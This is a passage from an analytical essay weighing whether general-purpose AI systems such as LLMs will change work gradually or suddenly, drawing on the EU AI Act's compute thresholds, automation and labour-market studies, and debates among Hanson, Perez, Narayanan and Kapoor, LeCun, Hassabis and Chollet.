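The EU's AI Act makes generality a legal criterion. It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. This is close to what people mean by a general-purpose learning system in the debate about sudden change. "Significant" and "wide" are matters of judgement, so the EU added a number that developers can calculate.

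The number is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Above 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and its developer must test it for serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission's 2025 guidelines use a lower figure, 10²³ operations, as a sign that a model which generates language, or makes images or video from text, is general-purpose.

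A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per adjustable number for each fragment of training text. Meta trained the largest Llama 2 model on about 2 trillion fragments, so its total is:

6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion = 8.4 × 10²³

That is about eight times the lower figure and a twelfth of the higher one. Fitting a line to three flats takes a few dozen operations, and counting the words in Graham's 8,000 messages takes perhaps a few million. No spreadsheet, thermostat or word-counting filter comes close to even the lower figure. A chess program trained with an enormous amount of compute would meet a test based on compute alone, but the generality requirement excludes it.

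Compute is only a rough proxy for capability. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less of it. If, for illustration, the amount needed halved every year, matching a model that took 10²⁵ operations in 2024 would take a quarter of that in 2026, which is below the threshold. Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, or let a finished model work longer on each question, which improves its answers without adding training compute. A specialised model for designing proteins might also be dangerous at a scale where a chatbot is not.

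Compute still has a practical advantage over capability, because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. The Act also treats the threshold as a presumption, so a developer may argue that its model lacks the capabilities in question. The Commission may designate a model below the threshold or change the threshold itself. The threshold is therefore a tolerable way to choose which models to examine first, as long as someone keeps it up to date.

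Like a speed limit, the threshold of 10²⁵ operations is a point that legislators chose on a single scale. Nothing special happens at exactly that point, but everyone can tell which side they are on. "AI" in the broad sense has no such scale, which is why the Commission needed exclusions and then had trouble with logistic regression and chess. A forecaster can use the narrower class, making predictions about general-purpose models above 10²³ operations that others can check. The cut-off is no reason to think that progress is faster above it than below it, and the models above it have only a few years of history, compared with several decades for computing as a whole.

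## The gradual record of computing

The objection's second premise is that computing has taken over mental work gradually. In support, Szabo argues that people have been building human intelligence into machines in little bits for centuries. Mechanical calculators took over arithmetic. In the early twentieth century, vacuum tubes took over simple logic, which combines true and false statements using "and", "or" and "not". Mainframes took over accounting and linear algebra in the 1950s and 1960s, and systems from Xerox, Apple and Adobe later took over typesetting.

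Szabo grants that each of these skills grew exponentially, or even faster, for a time. But he says the growth was always in a particular skill, such as arithmetic or typesetting, and never in general intelligence. At the start of the twentieth century, doing sums in one's head was one of the main signs of intelligence. Machines now do quadrillions of additions for each one done in a human brain, and hardly anyone thinks about it. Szabo also expects every such growth curve to flatten into an S shape as it nears a physical limit. He thinks specialised machines would beat a general one in the market anyway.

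This seems about right as a history of whole economies, but a technology that spreads gradually can still change a single trade suddenly, as happened in typesetting. American newspapers had for years used systems that let journalists type their articles straight into a computer. In January 1986 Rupert Murdoch moved his British newspapers to a new plant at Wapping in east London with a similar system, and within days he had dismissed more than 5,000 striking print workers.

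Szabo wrote more than a decade before ChatGPT, so we can now check the predictions he drew from the record. He thought learning programs would do well mainly where people could simulate the subject accurately, as they can with electric circuits, and that a store of text such as Wikipedia was nearly meaningless to a computer. He also pointed to ELIZA, a chat program from the 1960s that fooled some of its users. Computers had become vastly faster since then, yet people could probably still spot a chat program about as easily, so he concluded that programs' skill at conversation improves far more slowly than hardware. His conclusion fit the record up to then, but it was a poor forecast. Developers trained LLMs on exactly the kind of text he had dismissed, and conversation is one of the things LLMs do best.

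### Hanson's explanation of the steady rate

Hanson makes a similar argument about jobs. In "This Time Isn't Different", a blog post quoted at length in Afflictor's *We Remain A Very Long Way From Being Able To Automate All*, he says that every boom in automation brings predictions that machines will soon put everyone out of work, but machines keep displacing people at the same slow rate. He replies to enthusiasts that most of the earlier booms also had cheaper hardware, better algorithms and more data. He recalls in Reason that he left graduate school in physics during the AI boom of the 1980s and spent nine years researching AI.

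He also offers an explanation for the steady rate. Machines must reach a certain level of ability before they can displace the person doing a given job. If the levels for different jobs are spread fairly evenly over many orders of magnitude, machines can improve exponentially while jobs disappear only slowly.

As an invented example, suppose that machine ability grows tenfold every five years, or about 58% a year. The easiest job needs an ability of 1, the hardest needs a trillion, and each tenfold step brings the same share of jobs within reach. There are twelve steps, so machines take about 8.3% of jobs every five years, or 1.7% a year.

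This result depends on the thresholds being evenly spread. Suppose instead that half of all jobs have thresholds within the seventh step and the rest are spread evenly over the other eleven. Machines improve at the same rate as before, but they take about 0.9% of jobs a year for thirty years and then half of all jobs in the next five. Somebody looking back from year thirty would see an even calmer record than in the first case, with no sign of the coming jump.

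Hanson's argument depends on an explicit assumption that the thresholds for automating jobs are evenly spread. The steady rate of past job losses supports this assumption, but only for thresholds that machines have already passed. Whether the remaining thresholds lie close together depends on how much one system can do at once, which we can't determine by counting past job losses.

### Perez's argument that AI belongs to an older revolution

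The economist Carlota Perez treats AI as part of computing's record for a different reason. In *What Is AI's Place in History?* (2024), she defines a technological revolution as a cluster of closely related technologies, products and industries that transforms the whole economy, usually with a cheap new input and a new infrastructure. A single invention does not qualify. The information-technology revolution began in the 1970s with the microprocessor and made a leap in the 1990s with the internet. AI may be its third leap, but it depends on the internet, which depends on powerful chips, so Perez calls AI a revolutionary technology within a revolution that was already under way.

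Perez's closest parallel to AI is plastics. Nylon, polystyrene and synthetic rubber came midway through the age of oil, cars and mass production. They had almost endless uses and soon entered every industry. They also made many skills redundant and, she says, destroyed the economies of several countries that exported natural materials. Given this example, Perez's claim that AI is not a new revolution doesn't show that its effects will be slow or harmless.

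Perez also describes an uneven record. *The Social Shaping of Technological Revolutions*, her current research project, describes five great surges since the 1770s. Most lasted 50 to 60 years, and each began with a turbulent period that ended in at least one crash and a recession before the benefits spread widely. The present surge has gone on longer than the others, which Perez treats as an open question. She also allows that AI could prepare the ground for a sixth revolution, as electricity did when it developed during the age of steel. Her classification supports the claim that AI continues earlier computing, but gives little support to the claim that this makes sudden change less likely.

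### Ratings of 832 kinds of job

Writers of this kind of history have a lot of freedom in choosing examples. In AI Impacts' 2019 interview *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson said he would like someone to track the automation of American jobs over time as a rough measure of progress in AI. That December, he and Keller Scholl published such a study.

In *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis*, Scholl and Hanson (2019) took 1,505 expert reports on the automation of 832 kinds of job between 1999 and 2019, and looked for features of the jobs that predicted the ratings. They used O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes what each occupation involves and how automated it is. By these ratings, Carlson notes, people who run metal-turning machines have highly automated jobs and custom tailors don't.

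A new kind of automation should reach new kinds of work, such as drafting contracts or reading X-rays. If it had, the job features that predicted automation in 1999 should have predicted it less well in 2019. Scholl and Hanson found no such change. The same 25 features accounted for about 55% of the variation in the ratings, and the strongest predictor was whether equipment sets the pace of the work. Pay, employment and two published indices of vulnerability to automation accounted for only about 15%, and added little once the 25 features were in the model.

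The average level of automation didn't change significantly either, but this result is weaker because, as Hanson concedes in *Automation* on Overcoming Bias, the experts' standards may have drifted. An office full of word processors might have seemed highly automated in 1999 and ordinary in 2019, so a constant rating could be consistent with a large increase. The jobs had also changed in ways that should have raised automation by about a third of a standard deviation. Drift matters less for the finding about which jobs are automated, because a standard that rises equally for all jobs doesn't change their order.

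Scholl and Hanson also found that jobs which became more automated did not, on average, change in pay or employment. They infer that workers have little to fear even if an automation revolution comes. This inference goes too far because, by their own account, there was no revolution between 1999 and 2019, so the data can't show what one would do to wages. A Bureau of Labor Statistics article has the same limit. It tracked employment from 1999 onwards, with projections to 2029, in occupations that writers on automation often cite, and found little sign of accelerating job losses or of a break with earlier trends.

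The larger problem is that the study's data end in 2019, about three years before ChatGPT. In May 2025 Hanson added a note to Overcoming Bias' *No Recent Automation Revolution* saying that, according to Scholl, five more years of data change little. But O*NET updates slowly. *Within Occupation Changes Dominate Changes in What Workers Do*, a 2020 study of the same database, explains that each annual release has new information from workers on roughly 100 occupations and keeps the old ratings for the other 800. At that rate, about 200 of the 900 would have had new ratings two years after ChatGPT came out, so it is too early for the extra data to show much about the effect of LLMs.

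In a 2020 paper, the economist Michael Webb instead used patents to see what inventors were trying to do. He picked out verb-noun pairs in the patents, such as "diagnose" and "disease", and searched for similar pairs in descriptions of each occupation's tasks. The more often an occupation's tasks appeared in patents for a technology, the more exposed to that technology he counted it. Low-skilled work was most exposed to robots, middle-skilled work to software, and high-skilled work to AI. Liu et al. (2025) have since applied a related method to the years 1850 to 2010, using an LLM to reconstruct what each occupation involved in each decade.

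Webb's result is compatible with Scholl and Hanson's because inventors file patents before firms use the inventions, so the patents' targets could shift years before the ratings did. The two studies are harder to reconcile on what automation does to workers. Webb found that occupations highly exposed to earlier robots and software lost employment and pay. Hanson allows that some narrow groups, such as jobs that use robots, may show effects that disappear in the average over all automation.

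Webb's findings partly weaken the objection and partly support it. If AI is aimed at the work of doctors and analysts, whereas robots were aimed at that of welders, then who lost out before is a poor guide to who will lose out next. But to estimate AI's effect on wages, Webb assumed that it would displace people in the way earlier technologies had, only in different jobs. His study gives no reason to expect this displacement to happen faster.

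### Jobs since ChatGPT

More recently, researchers at the Yale Budget Lab have looked directly for a break from gradual change. They compare how fast the mix of occupations has changed since ChatGPT came out in November 2022 with how fast it changed when computers and the internet arrived. Their measure is roughly the share of workers who would have to change occupation to restore the old mix. If an economy of 100 people goes from 40 clerks and 60 nurses to 35 clerks and 65 nurses, the figure is 5%.

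The first edition of Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) found that the mix of occupations was changing slightly faster than in the past, but that the faster change had begun before AI was common at work. The mix shifted more in the 1940s and 1950s, according to TechRepublic's *Study*. The edition of 14 October 2026 still found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*. These nearly four years of data show no visible break and are the best current evidence for the second premise.

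However, the measure doesn't change when clerks remain clerks but do different work. *Within Occupation Changes Dominate Changes in What Workers Do* found that this kind of shift was the main way work changed between 2005 and 2015. The measure also shows little about whether the clerks are young or old.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, used records from ADP, a large payroll company. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most AI-exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the three least exposed. Employment in the more exposed group was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed group. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Employers seem to be hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more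 of them, and the falls are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks outright rather than to help with them.

The three economists describe their result as a pattern, not as an estimate of what AI did. The gap remains when they leave out technology firms or allow for higher interest rates and remote work. But it shrinks when they account for education, part of it appeared before generative AI was widespread, and it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys.

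Even if AI caused the whole gap, the pattern looks more like a gradual decline than a sudden collapse. The gap was 15% in July 2025 and 19% eleven months later. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, warned in 2025 that AI might eliminate half of entry-level office jobs by about 2030. If the gap kept widening at the same rate, it would reach about 36% by the middle of 2030. That would severely harm young graduates, but it would still be short of Amodei's figure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they don't know whether the pattern will speed up, level off or reverse.

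*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, also finds harm at the start of careers. Among new graduates with the most AI-exposed degrees, employment is initially down by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because more of them go into lower-paying sectors. A graduate who takes a lower-paying job isn't counted as unemployed, so the unemployment rate can stay steady even as new graduates earn less.

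Whether employment is falling among exposed workers of all ages depends on how "exposed" is defined. Pew Research Center's *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations* (2026) compared 2017–19 with 2023–26 and estimated that employment grew by about 9% in the most exposed occupations and shrank by about 3% in the least exposed. Almost all of the growth in exposed occupations went to men. By contrast, Moder and Pommer's *AI and the US labour market* found that from 2019 to 2025 employment fell by more than 4% in high-risk occupations and rose by 13% in low-risk ones. Pew counts any work that AI can do or help with, which puts accountants and software developers near the top. Moder and Pommer try to measure the risk that AI replaces the worker, and their high-risk group includes economists and graphic designers. In both comparisons, some of the change came before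 ChatGPT.

Announced layoffs are more dramatic. Business Today's *US jobs paradox* reports that employers cited AI in 116,175 planned US job cuts in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 54,836 in all of 2025. But companies have reasons to blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and US employers lay off well over a million people in an ordinary month. These cuts may be an early sign of something larger, but they are too few to noticeably affect national employment.

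### From invention to effect

Doug Elmendorf, a former director of the US Congressional Budget Office, says in Harvard Gazette's *Why AI hasn’t triggered mass layoffs — yet* (2026) that the effects of AI on the labour market so far have "very little predictive power" for the next five, ten or fifteen years. Earlier technologies took a long time to show up in the statistics, which supports his caution.

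The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. This became known as Solow's productivity paradox. Firms had been buying computers for decades, yet output per hour in the United States was growing more slowly than in the 1950s and 1960s. Growth picked up in the mid-1990s, about 25 years after the first microprocessor, and slowed again about ten years later.

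Part of the explanation is that buying a machine is easier than reorganizing work around it. The first factories to switch from steam often installed one large electric motor to turn the same shafts and belts, and gained little. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor and owners could arrange the building around the flow of work. Such a change costs money before it brings any gains. If a firm with 100 employees takes 10 of them off production to redesign its procedures, its output per employee temporarily falls by about 10%, because nobody counts a better procedure as output. Measured productivity can therefore fall just as a technology is starting to matter.

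Economists call electricity and computers general-purpose technologies, meaning they have uses in most industries, keep improving for decades and lead their users to further inventions. The term describes how widely a technology spreads and doesn't require one machine to do many tasks. The electric motor qualifies even though each motor may only ever turn one lathe.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to follow this path, which they divide into four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, individual people and firms adopt the products, and use spreads through society as organisations, habits and laws adjust. Fast progress in the first stage does little to speed up the last, where the pace depends on people and institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will take decades to spread through the economy, especially where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

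Firms' current experience with AI fits this account. Joseph Fuller of Harvard Business School estimates, in the Harvard Gazette article, that AI could automate or assist with 41% of all work tasks, but that only about a third of firms' experiments with it succeed. He says many companies don't train their staff, so employees use AI as a better search engine. Fuller expects this to be temporary, as cheaper and more specialised AI agents arrive.

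AI may also spread faster than electricity did. A factory owner in 1900 needed wires, a power station and often a new building, while an office that wants to use an LLM already has computers and an internet connection. Perez places AI inside the information-technology revolution because it depends on such existing technology. That dependence seems to favour the objection, but it is also a reason to expect AI to spread faster than earlier technologies did. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) cites a survey in which 46% of participating American adults were using LLMs at work by the middle of 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT came out. Reorganising work around AI may still take as long as it did with earlier technologies.

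Because of the delay, a calm labour market in 2026 is weak evidence about the 2030s. Take one of Szabo's S-shaped curves, and suppose that the share of offices that have reorganised around a technology after t years is

share = 1 / (1 + e^(−(t − 15) / 2.5))

After four years the share is about 1%, too small for any employment survey to detect. After ten years it is 12%, and after twenty it is 88%. The curve has no jump, but most of the change happens between years ten and twenty, and a straight line drawn through the first four years would miss nearly all of it. The numbers are invented, and a technology that never amounts to much would look the same in year four. Still, people who expect large effects shouldn't be able to use this excuse forever. If the statistics show as little change in 2035 as they do now, the objection will be much stronger.

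### How slow change adds up

Even if the objectors are right and change stays gradual, it can still replace most of the work people do, as it already has. Autor, Salomons and Seegmiller (2021), in *New Frontiers*, matched eight decades of new job titles with US census records and estimated that most current employment is in kinds of work that have appeared since 1940. If new work displaced old at a constant rate over that period and made up half of the total by 2018, the rate was about 0.9% a year. That is too slow to seem disruptive in any one year, but it replaces about 30% of work over a forty-year career.

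Some occupations disappeared entirely. Until the middle of the twentieth century, a "computer" was a person, often a woman, who did calculations for a living.

The people who gained also changed over time. Autor and colleagues find that new work appeared mostly in middle-paid production and office jobs for the first four decades after the Second World War. Since 1980 it has appeared mainly in highly paid professions and, to a lesser extent, in low-paid services. A clerk who lost her job to a machine in 1960 could often find new work at similar pay. A clerk who lost hers in 2000 was more likely to need a degree or take a pay cut, even though the machines had not arrived any more suddenly.

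## Whether general-purpose learning systems differ in kind

Forecasters can project computing's gradual record onto LLMs only if LLMs are the same kind of system as those that produced it. The main objection is that LLMs are different because earlier programs each did one job and an LLM does many. The obvious answer is that computers have always done many jobs. In 1936 Alan Turing described a single machine that could carry out the instructions for any other calculating machine, and an ordinary office computer is more or less that machine. Anyone who makes the objection therefore has to explain what is general now that wasn't general before.

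### What a new task costs

In this debate "general" can describe a machine that runs any program, a learning method that works on almost any set of examples, or one trained system that takes on many tasks. People often confuse the method with the trained system. In 2017 the AI company DeepMind used one method, AlphaZero, to train programs to play chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against themselves. But it trained a separate neural network for each game, and the network that had learned Go couldn't play chess. Bender, who makes the same distinction, is far more critical of the search for a "general learning algorithm" that could learn as flexibly as people do. A single trained LLM does many jobs, whether or not it can learn that flexibly.

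One practical difference between the three is what somebody has to supply for each new task. A general-purpose computer needs a program. An article from the Foresight Institute describes the older state of the art, in which programmers could get a computer to do any well-specified task if they put enough effort into that one task. A task was well-specified if they could lay out all its concepts in advance, along with code to recognise and use each one. People, by contrast, learn several new words a day.

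A learning method mainly needs data, often with the right answers attached. IBM's Watson, which beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, needed significant reprogramming, and people to score relevant data, before it could work in a field such as insurance. According to AI100's 2021 report, a single system that could handle many domains without extensive retraining was still work in progress. In 2022, before ChatGPT came out that November, the Oxford computer scientist Shadbolt wrote that AI systems "remain singular task-achieving architectures".

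With an LLM, the user supplies an instruction. The table gives invented prices for the three ways of setting up a task such as sorting a firm's incoming messages.

| Starting point | What the new task needs | Set-up cost | Cost per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose computer | A program | €50,000 | Close to zero |
| Learning method | Labelled examples | €5,000 | Close to zero |
| General-purpose learning system | An instruction | €50 | €0.002 |

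If the firm gets 10,000 messages a year, the LLM costs €70 in the first year, the trained classifier €5,000 and the hand-written program €50,000. But the LLM costs more per message than the classifier, so its advantage shrinks as the volume grows and disappears at about 2.5 million messages, when the extra running costs equal the €4,950 saved on set-up. A large mail provider passes that number very quickly, so it should train a classifier. The LLM remains cheaper for a dental practice, which will never get that many messages.

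The table leaves out the cost of mistakes. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) argues that AI moves complexity from one party to another, inside a firm or beyond it. With an LLM, much of the burden moves to whoever has to check the results. If an employee spends one euro's worth of time on each of the 10,000 messages, checking costs €10,000 a year, far more than the firm saves. The firm could measure the error rate on a sample instead, but somebody would have to label a few hundred messages by hand, so the firm would again need a small dataset, this time for testing. Setting up a task with an instruction is cheap mainly when mistakes cost little or people can spot them at a glance.

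### The ladder of generality

Narayanan and Kapoor place all these systems on a single scale they call the ladder of generality. Machines built for one job are at the bottom, followed by programmable computers, machine learning, neural networks with many layers, models trained in advance on huge amounts of data, and models tuned to follow instructions. Each step up reduces the effort needed to get a computer to do a new task.

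The early steps mattered as much as the recent ones. In 1946, operators could spend days setting switches and plugging in cables to give the American computer ENIAC a new problem. A few years later, computers kept their programs in memory, and operators could change the task by loading a different program. This greatly reduced the work of setting up a new task, but its effects on the economy took decades to appear.

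This is good evidence for continuity. LLMs extend a trend that began before anyone used the phrase "artificial intelligence", and Narayanan and Kapoor can accept that LLMs are more general than what came before. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they call their thesis a very weak claim: that we should treat AI as we treat other powerful general-purpose technologies. They also say the thesis is not specific to LLMs.

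But a ladder shows the order of the steps, not the time between them. One could date widespread machine learning to the 1990s, the breakthrough of many-layered networks to 2012, pre-trained language models to 2018 and popular instruction-following models to 2022. On those dates, the gaps shrink from more than a decade to four years. Other dates could give a steadier pace, so this is weak evidence of acceleration, but the ladder can't rule acceleration out either.

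Narayanan and Kapoor rely more on what happens after a model is built. A reviewer on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss work they admire, reads the ladder mainly as a metaphor for the slow, society-wide work of innovation and adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that setting up a translation program or a game player has become far easier. They deny that this holds where errors have serious consequences and nobody can simulate the task well. Their standard example is the self-driving car, which took many years of road testing to get from impressive demonstrations to a limited service.

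### Alexander's "blob" and the people who cleaned the data

Scott Alexander made the best-known case for a difference in kind in 2021. By then, OpenAI's programs could write essays, compose music and generate pictures. He said the company had achieved this by taking "a blob of learning ability" and working out how to direct it at each task, rather than by having three amazing teams work in parallel.

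That was a better description of a method than of a system. In 2021 OpenAI had one network for text, another for music and a third for pictures. Their designs were related, but the text network couldn't produce pictures. Bender's description of AI as separate systems with some similar components fits this example fairly well. The text network, GPT-3, was better evidence for Alexander's point, because users could already get it to translate, summarise or answer questions just by changing what they typed.

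A commenter on Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, objected that the description of directing the blob left out most of the work. Outside board games and video games, the commenter said, pointing a network at a problem rarely gives decent results. More than 90% of the job is cleaning up the data, and programmers build a lot of their own knowledge into the system as they do it. At one startup where the commenter had worked, the learning part was largely for show, to attract staff and money. The commenter also ranked tasks by how messy they are, estimating that games were perhaps 5–10% of the way to the complexity AGI would have to handle, recognising things 20–30%, and generating text or images 40–60%, with results clearly worse than mediocre human work. To the commenter, this suggested that AGI would take centuries of further progress.

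This was probably an accurate description of most machine learning in 2021, and it still applies to a company that trains its own model on its own records. It turned out to be a poor forecast about generating text and images. It also no longer describes how people set up a task with an LLM. In Salman and Basta's spam test, for example, nobody cleaned a training set for GPT-4.

Much of the old work continues out of the user's sight, as developers filter the training text and pay people to write and rate answers. But they do this once and spread the cost over every task the model will do. The commenter's point still partly holds, because developers also hire lawyers, doctors and programmers to write examples in their own fields. Skill that a model gets this way looks less like the result of general-purpose learning and more like the result of the old approach with a larger budget.

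A single model can do work from many occupations without a separate program for each. OpenAI's GDPval test, from September 2025, used tasks from 44 occupations, including legal briefs, engineering designs and nursing care plans. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks, and others in the same occupation compared each model's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. On 220 of the tasks, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert just under half the time. In December 2025 OpenAI reported about 71% for its own GPT-5.2.

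OpenAI has an interest in high scores on its own test, and every task came with the relevant files and a clear request. In an ordinary job, finding the files and working out what the client wants can take most of the day. The professionals who wrote the tasks had arguably already done the preparation, as the data cleaners did in 2021. In a more extreme case, Google announced that its AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt, then disclosed further down that the prompt had ended up many thousands of lines long. An instruction of that length is getting close to a program, although people can write it in plain language and the agents still wrote the code.

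### Whether specialised machines would win anyway

Szabo predicted that specialised machines would beat a general one in the market because modern economies are extremely specialised. His prediction doesn't require general systems to be impossible.

For large tasks he may well be right. The mail provider in the price example should train its own classifier, and the best model in Salman and Basta's test was the one with extra training on spam. But that model, Mixtral, began as a general LLM, so anyone who wants a specialized model can now start with a general one and train it a little more. A vast number of other tasks, such as sorting one clinic's complaint letters, are too small for anyone to build a specialized system for. The alternative to a general system is then an employee who has other things to do, so even a mediocre system may be the better choice.

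Hanson (1997) raised the economic question much earlier, in *Is Software Generality Overrated?* Three days after Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, he pointed out that a focused system built with standard software engineering had passed another AI milestone. He had no doubt that software as general as people would eventually be possible, but he wondered how long its costs would delay it. General software runs more slowly and takes longer to write, test and maintain. Software as general as people would also need their huge store of common sense, which would be daunting to write down. As for the benefits, many people already have more generality than their jobs let them use. He thought people might keep the general work while computers took over the routine work, with the boundary between them moving slowly.

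The common-sense item on Hanson's list has become much easier to supply, because LLMs pick up a good deal of common sense from text that people wrote for other reasons. General systems are still slower. The largest Llama 2 model does roughly 140 billion arithmetic operations for each fragment of text it writes, whereas Graham's filter looks up the words of a message and multiplies fifteen values. Hanson's point about unused generality applies less well to LLMs. A gifted clerk who files forms all day can't also be translating somewhere else, but a company can run copies of one model on both jobs at the same time, so it loses little by giving a copy narrow work.

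In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early writing on nanotechnology, expected AI to develop as a growing collection of services, each doing a bounded task, rather than as a single agent that can do everything. One service might translate, another design circuits, and others develop and test new services. The collection could be as general as one likes even if no single service was general.

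Current products partly fit Drexler's picture. In Google's operating-system project, agents had specialised roles and delegated work to other agents, and one agent's job was to catch cheating. But developers commonly create such roles by giving different instructions to the same model, which Drexler's picture allows but doesn't require. His view also gives the objection only limited support, because if some services develop new services, the collection could grow very quickly even though each member is narrow. Szabo's market argument supports the claim that systems will specialise, but not the claim that change will be slow.

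Bender claims that all these systems are purpose-built. On her account, an LLM models which words tend to follow which, and people then mistake its output for reasoning. She also warns that developers infer broad "capabilities" from scores on a finite set of tests. That warning is fair, since a model can pass a test by a shortcut that fails elsewhere, and passing many tests does not establish generality. But even if an LLM's only purpose is to produce likely text, it still has many uses. A firm that needs a letter translated, for example, can check whether the translation is right without settling whether the model reasons.

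### What "no free lunch" rules out

Another objection to general systems is mathematical and rests on the "no free lunch" theorems. David Wolpert proved that no learning method is better than any other when performance is averaged over all possible problems. Shortly afterwards, in 1997, he and William Macready proved the same for search and optimisation.

A small example shows why. Suppose there are three messages, each either spam or wanted, so there are eight possible combinations of labels. A filter sees the correct labels of the first two messages and has to guess the third. Whatever the first two labels are, the third message is spam in one combination and wanted in another, so any rule the filter follows is right in exactly four of the eight. Averaged over all eight combinations, a filter that learns from the examples does no better than one that guesses the opposite of what they suggest.

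Real messages that share words such as "click" and "winner" tend to share a label, and Graham's filter works because it relies on this pattern. The pattern would not hold if mail were drawn at random from all possible worlds. The theorem rules out a learner that is best at every conceivable problem, including the endless number with no pattern, but it allows one that does well at the many problems people actually have, which is all that "general-purpose" means in this debate.

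Goldfeder and colleagues, including the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, also argue that specialists should outperform general systems because energy is limited. A system that spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. They point to AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which made its large gains by concentrating on one scientific problem. They doubt that one system could predict protein shapes and fold laundry as well as two specialists could.

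This argument is persuasive for proteins and laundry, which have little in common, but many office tasks have a lot in common. Suppose that each of 100 tasks takes 100 units of training, and that 90 of those units teach reading and writing, which all the tasks share. Training 100 specialists from scratch would take 10,000 units, while training one generalist would take 1,090 (the shared 90, plus 10 for each task). Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share a structure, but warn that it can hurt when the tasks compete for the model's capacity. Which effect is larger depends on the tasks, and no theorem determines it in general.

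They also observe that some large models send each query to a specialised subset of their adjustable numbers, and they treat this as an admission that specialisation works. It may be, but the user still gives one instruction to one system without knowing which part will handle it, much as a patient can go to one hospital for most things even though it has specialised wards.

### LeCun and Hassabis on general intelligence

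The same dispute became public in December 2025. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that LeCun, then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence and that people's sense of themselves as general is an illusion. He gave the example of chess, at which "we suck" because human brains lack the memory to explore many lines of play at once. In an earlier talk in Paris, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he had made the point more gently, calling "AGI" a misnomer because human intelligence is quite specialised.

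Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. But he claimed that a general system can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that human brains and today's large AI models come close to this. In response to the chess example, he said that although machines play better, people invented chess, as well as science and the Boeing 747, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

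Goldfeder and colleagues answer that what is possible with unlimited time and memory hardly matters, since real people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They are right that Hassabis's appeal to principle is weak. It also can't show that anything has changed, because the ability to compute anything computable, given enough time and memory, is as old as Turing's machine. An office computer from 1990 has that kind of generality, and it can run a learning program as well.

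LeCun's argument has the opposite fault of setting the bar for generality too high. People are worse at chess than machines and can't navigate by echo like bats, but they can still do many more jobs than Deep Blue. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, a supplement to a book by the AI-risk writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes this reply. It grants that human intelligence isn't universal, but points out that although our ancestors rarely faced an engineering problem harder than making a spear, their descendants can do far harder engineering.

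The practical disagreement between Hassabis and LeCun is smaller than the insults suggest. Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which they propose to measure by how quickly a system acquires new skills. This is close to measuring the resources a system needs for a new task. Both men also agree that today's systems fall well short of people. Hassabis said at Davos in January 2026 that they were "nowhere near" AGI (Fortune, 2026). He remains much more optimistic than LeCun, and his co-founder Shane Legg has said that a minimal form of AGI could arrive as early as 2028.

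LeCun has a more specific objection to LLMs, which is that their errors pile up. If a model has a chance e of going wrong at each step and can never recover, its chance of getting through n steps is

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

An LLM that makes errors on 1% of steps and cannot correct them completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time and a 500-step task less than 1% of the time. Without error correction, LLMs would be general only over short tasks. Programmers make mistakes every few lines and still finish long programs, because they run the code and fix what breaks. A model that can check its work does the same, so this calculation applies only to the errors it fails to notice. The length of the tasks that models can finish therefore has to be measured.

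### Old skills and new ones

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher, distinguishes skill at particular tasks from the ability to acquire new skills. Definitions of intelligence tend to combine the two, but a system could have thousands of skills and be unable to learn another. In his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, he argues that neural networks are large curves fitted to data and struggle with anything really new. On this view, an LLM that carries out an unfamiliar instruction is reapplying something it stored during training.

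If Chollet is right, the "new" tasks in the definition of a general-purpose learning system are often new only to the user. Nobody had asked GPT-4 to sort those 10,000 messages before, but its training text surely included many discussions of spam. His criticism is somewhat weaker now that the best score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games from the organisation he co-founded, has risen from below 1% in March 2026 to above 60% in September. Still, an LLM's adjustable numbers normally stay fixed while people use it. If it is taught a firm's odd filing system on Monday, it can use that system on Tuesday only if somebody saves the notes and supplies them again, whereas a new employee would remember it.

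Whether a system can do more than recombine its training data may matter less for the labour market than for a theory of intelligence. Most working days contain few tasks that nobody has done before. A system that can only recombine its training data could take over much bookkeeping and routine correspondence, though it would be a poor guide to a field that nobody has written about.

### Difference in kind or more of the same

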